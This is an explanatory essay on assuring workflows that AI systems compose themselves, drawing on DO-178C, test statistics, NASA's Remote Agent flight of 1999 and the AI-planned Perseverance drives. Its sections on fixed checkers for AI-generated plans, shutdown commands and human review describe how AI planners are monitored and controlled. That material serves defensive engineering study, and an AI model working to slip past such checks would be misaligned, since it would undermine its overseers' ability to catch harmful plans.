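# Assurance for workflows that AI systems compose themselves

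## How fixed automation is assured, and what that assumes

Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. Engineers developed its methods for railways, aircraft, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, and developers of ordinary business software use looser versions of them. These methods all assume that people write the automation, other people review and test it, someone approves it, and it then runs unchanged until someone deliberately alters it.

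A workflow is the set of steps, branches and tool calls that complete a task. A planner, a search procedure or a language model can now assemble one by itself, sometimes a new one for every task. Such a workflow may start running a second after it is assembled, before anyone has read or tested it. How much is lost this way depends on what review, testing and approval achieve for automation that people write, and on how much of their value requires the automation to stay the same.

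### A refund process, from requirements to change control

A programmer at an online shop might write a refund process with six steps. The program reads the customer's request, looks up the order, checks whether it is eligible (less than 30 days old and either returned or faulty), computes the refund, holds any refund above 200 euros for a supervisor to approve, and pays and records the payment. A request can take four routes: ineligible, paid at once, paid after approval, or refused by the supervisor.

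*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the sequence that safety engineers follow for systems such as flight control. The same sequence fits the refund process with little change. It begins with identifying hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One established method of finding them is HAZOP, in which analysts use guidewords to ask what would happen if each output came late, wrong or not at all. If a refund is late, the customer asks again and the shop pays twice. If it is wrong, the money goes to a stranger's account. If a record is missing, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

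The analysts then change the design, for instance by giving every refund a unique number so that the bank rejects a duplicate. This change also has hazards, such as two refunds getting the same number, so the analysts repeat the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and that many of the worst accidents came from components that each worked as intended but interacted badly.

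The requirements come out of this. They describe what the process must bring about in the world, such as that no customer gets back more than they paid and no order produces two refunds. The specification describes how the program will achieve that. Validation checks that the requirements and specification are the right ones, and verification checks that the program meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby split verification into three tasks: checking that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code no requirement called for, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm.

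In the shop, a second programmer reads the code with these questions in mind. Each test carries the number of the requirement it exercises, so people can spot untested requirements and code that no requirement explains. A manager approves version 1.0. When the finance department later wants the supervisor's limit raised to 500 euros, somebody has to work out which requirements and tests the change affects, rerun those tests and get the new version approved.

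### The assurance case and its strictest user

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the requirement is safety. For the shop, the top claim might be that no customer receives more than they paid, for card payments in euros through the current bank. Smaller claims support the top one, and these rest on evidence such as test results and review records. In *Explicate '78*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) insist that the argument also needs a warrant, which is a reason why the premises are enough. For example, forty passed tests are evidence for a claim, but they establish it only with an argument that those forty are enough.

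An assurance case may not hold outside its stated setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of software that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Its predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which shift with demand for beds, so a case that holds in one hospital may fail in another even if the software is unchanged.

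Certification adds an outside party. Its standard definition, used by Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. In aviation the third party is the regulator, and Cofer (2012) stresses in *Formal Methods and DO-178C* that its recognition has legal force. Nobody certifies a refund process, though an auditor may review it.

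Makers of airborne software use DO-178C to show that their work deserves approval. RTCA, a standards body, published it in December 2011. The FAA accepts it as one means of compliance among possible others in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in full. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from Level A, where the effect is catastrophic, to Level E, which has no objectives.

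Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. At Level D, its two main premises are that the software's high-level requirements properly refine what the aircraft needs from the software, and that the final executable code satisfies those requirements. Level C adds more detailed requirements and a software architecture between the high-level requirements and the code. At Level B, a further list of checks must be independent, meaning that nobody approves their own work. The extra objectives at Level A all serve to increase confidence, without adding any claims about the product itself.

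Some of that confidence comes from coverage, a measure of how much of a system's possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. The shop's eligibility rule (recent, and either returned or faulty) shows how the demand grows:

- Statement coverage, which starts at Level C, is complete once every line of code has run.
- Decision coverage, which Level B adds, needs the rule to come out both true and false, so at least two test orders.
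- Modified condition/decision coverage, for Level A, needs tests in which each of the three conditions flips the result by itself. Four well-chosen orders achieve this, out of eight possible combinations.

When tests based on the requirements don't run all the code, developers can add more such tests to cover the rest, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. If these tests still can't reach some of the code, that code probably isn't called for by any requirement.

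Two of Holloway and Graydon's findings limit where this model applies. First, DO-178C establishes that software is correct, and safety is inferred from that. The inference holds only if a separate safety process has supplied adequate requirements and assigned the right level. If nobody at the shop thought of duplicate refunds, a perfectly verified program will still pay them. Second, they note that DO-178C alone would poorly serve developers who write their own requirements. The same concern applies to much business software, and more strongly to any AI system that works out its own sub-goals.

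They also found that, for many objectives, neither the standard nor its supporting material explains why meeting them is enough. The committee that wrote the standard agreed on nearly all the objectives but on few of the reasons for them. Confidence in the standard therefore rests largely on its track record. Rushby (2009) similarly argues in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that certification by standards works in conservative fields, where there is time to add lessons from earlier systems to the rules. The lessons in DO-178C come from software that people designed and finalized before it flew.

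### When a program writes the program

Aviation has experience with machine-generated software. A code generator takes a model, such as a diagram of a control law, and turns it into source code. DO-330, a companion document from the same month as DO-178C, covers such tools through a procedure called tool qualification. A developer must qualify a tool when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. If the generated code goes through the same reviews and tests as handwritten code, the generator needs no qualification.

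Where qualification applies, its rigour depends on what a faulty tool could do. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, distinguishes three cases: a tool whose output becomes part of the flight software, which can insert an error; a tool that only checks, which can at worst miss one; and a checking tool whose results the developer also uses to justify skipping some other activity. The tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Under the FAA's scheme, a tool whose output becomes part of the flight software needs TQL-1 for Level A software, TQL-2 for Level B, TQL-3 for Level C and TQL-4 for Level D. A tool that only checks needs no more than TQL-5 at any software level. If the developer also uses its results to justify skipping another activity, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B.

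According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as assuring the software itself and gives confidence only in the translation: "What is in the model is in the code". People still have to verify the model. The developer must also write down every translation rule, check the rules and test that the tool follows them. It is hard to see how a language model that turns "sort out this customer's complaint" into a list of steps could be qualified this way, since there is no list of translation rules to check.

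In principle, a developer can leave a tool unqualified and verify its output with a qualified checker, which is cheaper than qualifying the tool. Pothon lists four conditions: the checker must cover every objective that applies to the output, it must run in the right configuration, no single error may affect both programs, and the unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with the checker. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied this approach for model checkers, which are large programs that prove properties of a design. The model checker outputs its proof in a form that a much smaller program can verify, and the team investigated qualifying the smaller program instead of the model checker.

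### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose each run of the refund process fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean record, so a tester can rule it out with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

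*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean refunds put the failure rate below about 1%. A rate of one in a million takes three million clean runs.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that critical systems are safe enough. Catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that tests alone would need about 115,000 years to support that. Certifiers reach the required confidence by examining the design first. If the examination leaves them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours without failure justify a forecast of about 10*n* more. Without that knowledge, the same testing justifies only 50% confidence in another *n*. Tests of a workflow that nobody has examined support only this weaker forecast.

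The 3/*n* bound also depends on conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby consider onerous. Testers must draw the inputs at random from the mix that arrives in real use, and the test set-up must reproduce the real environment. Whoever or whatever judges the results must judge correctly, and the future must resemble the past. For example, three hundred refunds from June are weak evidence about the first week of January, when many people return presents.

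Bloomfield and Rushby also require a record without failures, and say that the number of tests needed would otherwise be astronomical. For modest targets that seems too pessimistic, since one failure in *n* runs only moves the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The bigger problem is that once the programmer repairs the fault, the shop has a new program and, strictly, the count of runs goes back to zero.

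### Ten steps, twenty tools

Suppose the shop replaces its program with an agent, a language model that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as an order lookup, a payment or an e-mail. The old process had four routes, but an agent that takes 10 steps and can choose any of 20 tools at each step has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 325 years.

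The figure is only a rough count. It undercounts by ignoring the values passed to each tool, so a refund of 20 euros and one of 20,000 count as the same sequence. It also includes many nonsensical sequences that no competent model would produce. But if only one sequence in a million makes sense, ten million remain, which is still far too many for anyone to read or for a test suite to cover. Adding a twenty-first tool raises the total by 63%.

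A good reply is that the 3/*n* bound does not depend on the number of possible sequences. A tester can therefore test the composer, the system that assembles the workflow. If the tester keeps the model, its instructions and its tools fixed, draws 300 real tasks at random, judges every outcome correctly and finds no failures, the bound again puts the failure rate below 1%. This reasoning is sound, and such a test probably provides the best statistical evidence available for a composer whose workings nobody can inspect.

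However, this result only bounds the average failure rate. Those 300 tasks exercised at most 300 sequences, and the sequence that is about to send 4,000 euros to an unusual account may well never have run before. An average of 1% could still hold if failures cluster in the rare, expensive cases. The bound also stops applying when the supplier updates the model or the shop rewrites its instructions, because either change produces a different composer.

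### The assumptions that give way

Aviation faced a similar problem with flight controllers that adapt in the air, for example to damage. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, traced the difficulty to the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. A controller that learns can have infinitely many internal settings, so no feasible amount of review, testing or conventional analysis can show that every setting meets the requirements. Testers may not know what the right output is, because it depends on a learned state they cannot observe.

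Wilkinson and colleagues proposed relying less on testing and more on mathematical analysis, limiting what the controller may learn, and monitoring it in flight. They conceded that no known technique measured coverage of the learned states. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that no learning controller had reached commercial service after five decades of research, and gave certification as the reason.

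An adaptive controller changes its settings within a structure that people designed. An AI system that composes its own workflow also creates the structure, so four assumptions of ordinary assurance no longer hold.

The most obvious assumption is that a fixed artefact exists before use. A reviewer can read the refund program before it runs. Before the agent runs, the reviewer has only a model, some instructions and a set of tools. Every tool can pass review as correct, and the agent can still call them in a dangerous order, such as paying a refund before checking eligibility. Hazard analysts already found accidents caused by bad interactions between sound parts the hardest to foresee, even when the interactions were few and drawn on a diagram.

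Ordinary assurance also assumes an author who can explain the work. The programmer knows why the eligibility check comes before the payment and can point to the requirement behind it. Tambon and colleagues draw the general contrast that programmers write the rules of conventional software, whereas machine learning derives them from data. A language model will give a reason for any step on request, but that reason is also model output and needs checking as much as the step does. Steps are also harder to trace to requirements. In the refund program, a step without a requirement is easy to spot, but in a composed workflow many steps may have no source except the model's judgement that they would help.

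Assurance for fixed automation also assumes that tests exercise what will run. This is true almost by definition for a fixed program, since the approved version and the tested version are the same file. An agent, however, composes different workflows in service from the ones it composed in testing, so the test results support at best a statistical inference about what will run.

Finally, change control assumes that changes are rare and visible. When an applicant modifies approved software, the FAA requires a change impact analysis to determine how far the effects reach and what must be verified again. That analysis starts by comparing two versions. An agent that composes a workflow for every task in effect issues a new version each time, and the model's supplier may make the changes that most affect the agent's behaviour without the organisation using the agent being able to see them.

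### Degrees of composition

How many of these assumptions still hold depends on when the workflow's steps become fixed. Four degrees are worth naming separately.

| Degree | When the steps become fixed | What a reviewer can examine before the run | What earlier clean runs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow: a person wrote it, and only the inputs vary | At approval | The whole workflow, with its author at hand | A bound on this workflow |
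| Frozen workflow: an AI system generated it once, and it then runs unchanged | At the end of generation | The whole workflow, without an author who can account for it | A bound on this workflow |
| Per-task workflow: an AI system generates a new one for each task, before execution | Just before the run | The plan, in whatever time is available | A bound on the composer's average |
| Stepwise workflow: an AI system chooses each step after seeing the result of the last | During the run | The next action only | A bound on the composer's average |

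Even a fixed workflow can involve some hidden composition, when a table of settings decides which steps run. DO-178C treats such a table as a parameter data item, and at Level B someone independent must verify that it is correct and complete. This precedent is useful because a plan that a language model writes for another program to execute is technically the same kind of data.

A frozen workflow has no author who can explain it, but it keeps almost everything else that the assurance of fixed automation relies on. Reviewers can read it, testers can run exactly what will go into service, and any later change shows up as a difference between two files. By the logic of DO-330, it resembles the output of an unqualified code generator, which is acceptable if it is fully verified. However, reviewers must work out the workflow's purpose for themselves, and generated workflows can be long.

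A workflow composed for a single task exists as a file only briefly. A person can read a six-step plan before approving it but can hardly read thousands of plans a day, so a program called a checker has to decide whether each plan is acceptable. Because the checker stays fixed, people can specify, review, test and qualify it as they would fixed automation, provided they can define an acceptable plan precisely enough for a program to recognize one.

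The full sequence of steps in a stepwise workflow exists only once the workflow has ended, so nobody can approve it in advance. A check can still stop the next action, and a log can show the sequence afterwards. The lack of advance approval matters when harm comes from the steps combined, as when one customer receives ten refunds of 190 euros, each under the supervisor's limit. Many agents also move between degrees during a task. An agent that writes a plan, starts on it and revises it when a tool returns an error has moved from per-task to stepwise, and whoever approved the original plan approved only the steps before the revision.

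## NASA's Remote Agent, 1999: a planner that commanded a spacecraft

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One was the Remote Agent, software from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that composed its own plans on board. A ground team usually writes a spacecraft's commands as a timed sequence and checks it against the operating rules before sending it. The Remote Agent received goals instead, and nobody could check its plans before it carried them out. Any assurance had to come from earlier work on the planner, which the engineers recorded in unusual detail.

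### From goals to commands

The Remote Agent's three main components were a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes them at length.

The planner worked from brief goals, an initial state and a domain model. The goals for the flight included running the ion engine for at most 12 hours and spending an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit from pictures of asteroids. The initial state included where the spacecraft was pointing and whether the camera was on. The domain model was a set of rules, written by people, about which activities exist and how they must fit together in time. Under one rule, thrusting uses 2,416 watts, the engine must be in standby immediately before and after, and the spacecraft must point steadily in the thrust direction throughout.

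The planner started with the goals and the initial state and added what the rules required. If the goal was to thrust and the spacecraft was pointing at Earth, the plan needed a turn first. The planner got an estimate of the turn's duration from the attitude-control software, then tried to schedule it. If the turn conflicted with a picture-taking session, the planner undid its most recent choice and tried another, a method called chronological backtracking. It stopped when the plan satisfied every rule or when time ran out. Generating a plan took 50 to 90 minutes on Deep Space 1's 20-megahertz processor.

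The executive then broke each planned activity into commands. "Take navigation images" became a series of snapshots, with a check that the camera stayed on. Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings. When they did not match, it identified the most likely fault and proposed a repair, such as repeating a command or resetting a device. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan starting from that state.

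The plan was a per-task workflow, in the previous section's terms. The executive also made choices during the run, but within procedures that people had written.

### An oracle for plans

A planner can fail by finding no plan in the time allowed or by producing an incorrect one. Smith, Feather and Muscettola reason in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that plans will be correct if the domain model implies the spacecraft's requirements and the planner enforces the model. Ideally they would have proved that the model implies the requirements, but they judged that problem almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can settle every case, so they ran tests.

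Testers need a way to tell good results from bad ones, called an oracle. Checking the time limit was trivial. To check correctness, the team wrote a program that read each plan into a database and tested it against requirements written in formal logic. They wrote these requirements separately from the larger domain model, because if the model had been the only standard, a plan that followed a wrong rule in it would have passed. Spacecraft engineers reviewed an English version of the requirements. The oracle also tested plans against the model's own rules, translated into logic, to catch cases where the planner broke one. Smith and colleagues concede that the requirements could still have been incomplete, or the English version wrong.

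The team used this oracle to test the planner on the ground. The same kind of program can also check each plan just before it runs, which is closer to how engineers handled Perseverance's AI-planned drives in 2025.

Even with an automatic oracle, running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks. Running them took only a tenth of a week. The team spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and test tools, mostly because the planner's inputs and interfaces kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing the oracle's output. The oracle could identify which requirement a plan had broken but not why, so a person had to work that out. The team repeated this cycle for each new release, every six to eight weeks.

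The figure of 289 is slightly uncertain. Smith and colleagues list test sets of 126, 119 and 22 cases, which total 267. The difference is 22, so they may have counted the last set twice. Bernard and colleagues give the figure as 269.

### Choosing a few hundred cases out of billions

The testers described the planner's input with twenty parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera switch and the length of turns. Several could take any value in a huge range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each, partly by intuition. These values still allow about 30 billion combinations, including some that could never occur.

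The team cut this down with all-pairs selection, which requires only that every pair of values, for any two parameters, appears together in at least one test. Suppose there are three parameters with two values each. Testing every combination takes eight cases, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Case | Camera switch | Spacecraft points at | Shortest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | Earth | 1 second |
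| 2 | off | asteroid | 10 seconds |
| 3 | ready | Earth | 10 seconds |
| 4 | ready | asteroid | 1 second |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. If the planner fails whenever the camera is off and the spacecraft points at Earth, case 1 will reveal the failure. If the failure also requires the shortest activity to last 10 seconds, none of the four cases will reveal it.

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters, because the number of cases grows only logarithmically. A system with eighty parameters needs just a few hundred cases. The method produced 126 cases for the Remote Agent's twenty parameters.

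Failures in all-pairs cases are hard to diagnose because each case differs from the normal scenario in many ways. The team therefore added 119 "all-values" cases, each changing one parameter of a scenario known to work. If one failed, the changed parameter was the likely cause.

Nobody could measure how much of the planner's behaviour these tests covered. Code coverage, the usual measure, is a poor guide to how thoroughly a planner has been tested, because much the same search code runs for every plan and the variety comes from the model. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure designed for planners and had no time to develop one. They suggested counting how many of the model's rules a test suite exercises, or testing combinations of goals that compete for the same resource. Without an established measure, they judged subjectively whether the tests were adequate and probably ran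 more cases than they needed.

### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sort the planner's known defects by type and by the tests that exposed them:

| Defect | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

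The two systematic test sets caught 88% of the defects in the first two rows and about half of those in the others. The last column includes the 22 interface tests as well as bugs that developers found by accident. Changing one parameter at a time found most of what the systematic tests found, and changing pairs added about a quarter more. Smith and colleagues guess from this that testing triples would add even less.

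That guess needs some caution, because the table lists only defects that were found. These tests were least likely to expose defects that depend on three or more values at once, so those are also the most likely to be missing from the table. One such bug, found by luck, depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next picture session and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. An equation relating the three would have shown where to test, but the test generator used no information about the structure of the domain model.

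The table also shows that before testing, the planner had 51 known defects that led to incorrect plans. Each of those plans would have gone straight to the executive.

### Late changes

The team mainly tested variations of the scenarios it expected to fly, chiefly one lasting six days. This gave good confidence in scenarios close to those and very little in others. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project ruled out switching the camera off and limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so the team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

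The shorter schedule left less slack between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports 22 requests for changes to the planner in 1999, all for problems found outside the formal tests. Most came from searches that thrashed without reaching a plan. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Smith and colleagues write that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe the failures it caused.

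It was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on whether the planner could produce a new plan whenever a fault forced it to. A fault could occur at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario. Using their knowledge of the model, the engineers found 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for such a failure. They also designed the scenario so that the troublesome combinations of rules would not arise.

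Fixing bugs became harder as the flight approached, because every fix produced a version that nobody had fully tested. From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on each change. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often left a known bug in place and restricted the scenario to avoid it.

A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault-protection software, would shut the Remote Agent down completely, so the spacecraft did not depend on the planner being right. Until it was shut down, the Remote Agent could do harm in two ways: by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by issuing improper commands. To test for overuse, engineers made it run a script that deliberately consumed those resources. To guard against improper commands, subsystem specialists read through records of the normal scenarios, and engineers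 ran automatic checks of the flight rules.

### The flight

The two-day scenario started on Monday, 17 May 1999, and confirmation reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The project had lost a week to an unrelated spacecraft problem, so managers skipped an easier 12-hour trial that would have used a plan made on the ground.

The first surprise was that the planner backtracked far more than it had in a ground rehearsal the day before, under conditions everyone believed were identical. The plan it produced was still correct. Engineers later found that the spacecraft's list of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Nayak and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence of robustness, but it also shows that the team did not know exactly what input it was giving the planner.

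The planner then handled a simulated fault, a camera switch stuck on, by producing a new plan. The spacecraft turned, took its pictures and started the engine. Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the experiment, controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy. The controllers collected diagnostic data, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met.

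By late afternoon the team had found the fault in the executive's code and written a patch. Overnight they spent about ten hours designing and testing a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. On Wednesday the project accepted the new scenario but refused the patch, because nobody had tested it enough. Managers thought the bug was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and they preferred that risk to the unknown effects of a change.

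That estimate rested on experience from the ground test beds, where testing had not revealed the fault. The team also prepared a procedure for completing most of the objectives if the executive stuck again. The executive did not stick on Friday, when the Remote Agent ran for six hours and dealt with three more simulated faults. A message about the engine's state was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine's state was wrong for the rest of the run. The error caused no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives.

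### How the executive got stuck

The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that the processor switches between. Two of them exchanged signals. To avoid missing a signal while busy, a thread kept a count of signals and checked it before going to sleep. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show the gap in this precaution:

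1. Thread A checks the count, sees no new signal and decides to sleep.
2. Before A falls asleep, the processor switches to thread B. B sends its signal and then waits for an answer from A.
3. The processor switches back to A, which goes to sleep waiting for a signal that has already come.

Each thread now waits forever for the other, which is a deadlock. A fault like this, where the result depends on which thread acts first, is called a race condition. The fix is to put both the check and the decision to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

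The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's test bed. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below one in a thousand, provided the runs resemble real use. Yet the fault appeared on the first flight. The ground runs probably did not resemble the flight closely enough, though extraordinary bad luck is also possible. Havelund and colleagues note that thread timing is very sensitive to the operating environment, such as which other tasks are running, and that testers cannot control it.

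### Model checking

A model checker addresses this problem by exploring every order in which the threads can run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an ordinary test tries one of them. The checker works on a simplified model of the program with a limited number of states. It visits every state the model can reach, keeps track of those it has already visited, and tests whether a stated property holds. If the property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

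Havelund and colleagues at NASA Ames had tried this on part of the executive in April and May 1997, using a checker called SPIN. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the original code to a 500-line model. They then checked that every task releases its locks (its exclusive claims on parts of the spacecraft's state) before it ends, and that a task is stopped if a condition it relies on stops being true.

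They found five errors. Four were concurrency errors, and one of these had exactly the same form as the later flight fault, a gap between a check and the sleep that followed it. The developers said that testing would probably not have found these errors.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one more, although each search ran in 20 seconds or less. Deciding by hand what to leave out of the model took the most work. The errors the checker found were all real, but nobody proved that the simplified model preserved every error in the code, so a search that found none would not have guaranteed that the code was free of errors.

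The 1997 check did not prevent the deadlock in flight because it was meant to evaluate the tool, and the team lacked the resources to cover the whole executive. Developers also wrote the faulty code after the check ended, in a different part of the program.

After the deadlock, the same group tested whether it could find the fault over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. On Friday afternoon some members began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a model, and on Sunday morning the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. The test was only partly blind, because the group had heard that the problem involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and several members recognized the pattern from 1997. Still, the result suggests that searching new code for a known error pattern would have taken little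 effort.

*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) cites work that also used model checking to validate the domain models of both the planner and Livingstone. The Remote Agent's engineers expected these models to change from mission to mission.

### A clean planner and a faulty executive

Mission staff had been least comfortable with the planner, the component that composed new workflows, but it showed no fault in flight. The fault that did occur came from ordinary human-written code in the component that carried out the plans.

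This does not show that composed plans are safer than handwritten code. The planner had 233 problem reports before the flight, compared with 100 for the executive, so the engineers had already found many of its defects. They had also shaped the flight scenario to avoid the planner's known weaknesses. The planner was also easier to test. It took an input, searched, and returned a plan, with almost no dependence on real-time events, so tests on a ground workstation were a good guide to how it would behave in space. The executive was harder to test because it depended on timing that varied between machines.

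Bernard and colleagues, engineers on the project, explain that they chose test cases to exercise the domain models and tested the general-purpose engines, including the executive's, only as a side effect. They recommend verifying the engines with formal methods. Formal verification is expensive, but the engines stay the same from one mission to the next, so the cost can be spread over several missions. Each new domain model would still need its own validation.

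The flight adds little evidence about the planner's reliability. It lasted about 35 hours, and the scenarios called for only a handful of plans. Five plans without a fault would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%. Nearly all the justified confidence in the planner came from the ground tests, which covered a narrow range of goals. The flight did show that on-board planning could work, and that the arrangements for stopping the planner and recovering were sound enough to handle a real fault.

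### How NASA checked later planners

Later missions used on-board planners for much longer. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists over 12 years of use on the Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite, from 2003 to 2017, and 14 months on a small satellite called IPEX. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a layered design with redundant safeguards, meant to make the agent's mistakes less likely to harm the spacecraft. Engineers tested both satellites' planners with normal, extreme and random parameter values, much as the Remote Agent team had varied its baseline.

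Reich and Chien considered such scenario tests insufficient for the On Board Planner of the Perseverance Mars rover, because the rover is more complex than those satellites and its surroundings and activities are less predictable. JPL addressed this partly by using a simpler planner, which places activities in order of priority and never backtracks. This prevents the kind of endless search that affected the Remote Agent. JPL could also prove that the planner always finishes, by showing that every part of the algorithm does a bounded amount of work.

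The test campaign started with individual capabilities, such as managing energy or preheating motors. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports 154 requirements, tested through 32 groups of test cases, and 57 anomalies that the team resolved by changing the software or adding an operating rule. A matrix linked every requirement to the tests that supported it, which gave the team a measure of how well the tests covered the requirements, but not the schedules the planner might produce. Unlike the Remote Agent team, the engineers also had hundreds of Martian days of real plans from the same rover. They converted some of these and ran them in simulation with the planner in control.

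The planner took over on 5 October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had operated for more than 700 Martian days and revised its schedule an average of 16 times a day. That is about 11,000 revisions, each made without a person checking it first.

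## Perseverance, 2025: checking each plan and not the planner

On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that JPL had to gain confidence in the rover's On Board Planner itself, because that planner adjusts the schedule on the spot. Claude worked on Earth before the drives, so there was time to check its plans.

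### From orbital pictures to wheel tracks

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live. For 28 years human drivers have studied the terrain, marked a route with waypoints and sent the whole route to the rover. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover starts a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres from the last. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude took over this task using pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars, and data on the slope of the ground. Claude had to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and plot a continuous path among them.

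Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the planning in more detail. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticized the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers had created for earlier Mars rovers.

The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover that they use every day, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the readings a rover reports about itself). NASA JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way. The number of variables doesn't measure how many situations were tested. A replica can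 track half a million readings through one drive over one version of the terrain, and if the terrain data omits a hazard, the simulated rover will drive over the spot unaffected.

People also reviewed the route, and Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. Where the path ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, the drivers divided the route more finely, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. This is the only correction that either organisation describes, and it came from the drivers' review, not the simulation. A reviewer who had only Claude's orbital images might well have approved the original route.

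NASA JPL's claim that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is too strong. Human input went beyond the edits. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers set the first stretch of the 10 December drive from the rover's own images.

After JPL transmitted the plan, the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, provided one more safeguard on Mars. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how AutoNav photographs the ground while the rover is moving, builds a 3D map of hazards and picks a course between waypoints. It may choose routes only inside marked areas called keep-in zones. AutoNav can steer around a rock too small to see from orbit, but it works only from the rover's own viewpoint and can't plan far ahead, so it can't make up for a route that leads somewhere bad. A 3D map of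 the surface also probably reveals rocks better than soft sand, where the Spirit rover got permanently stuck in 2009.

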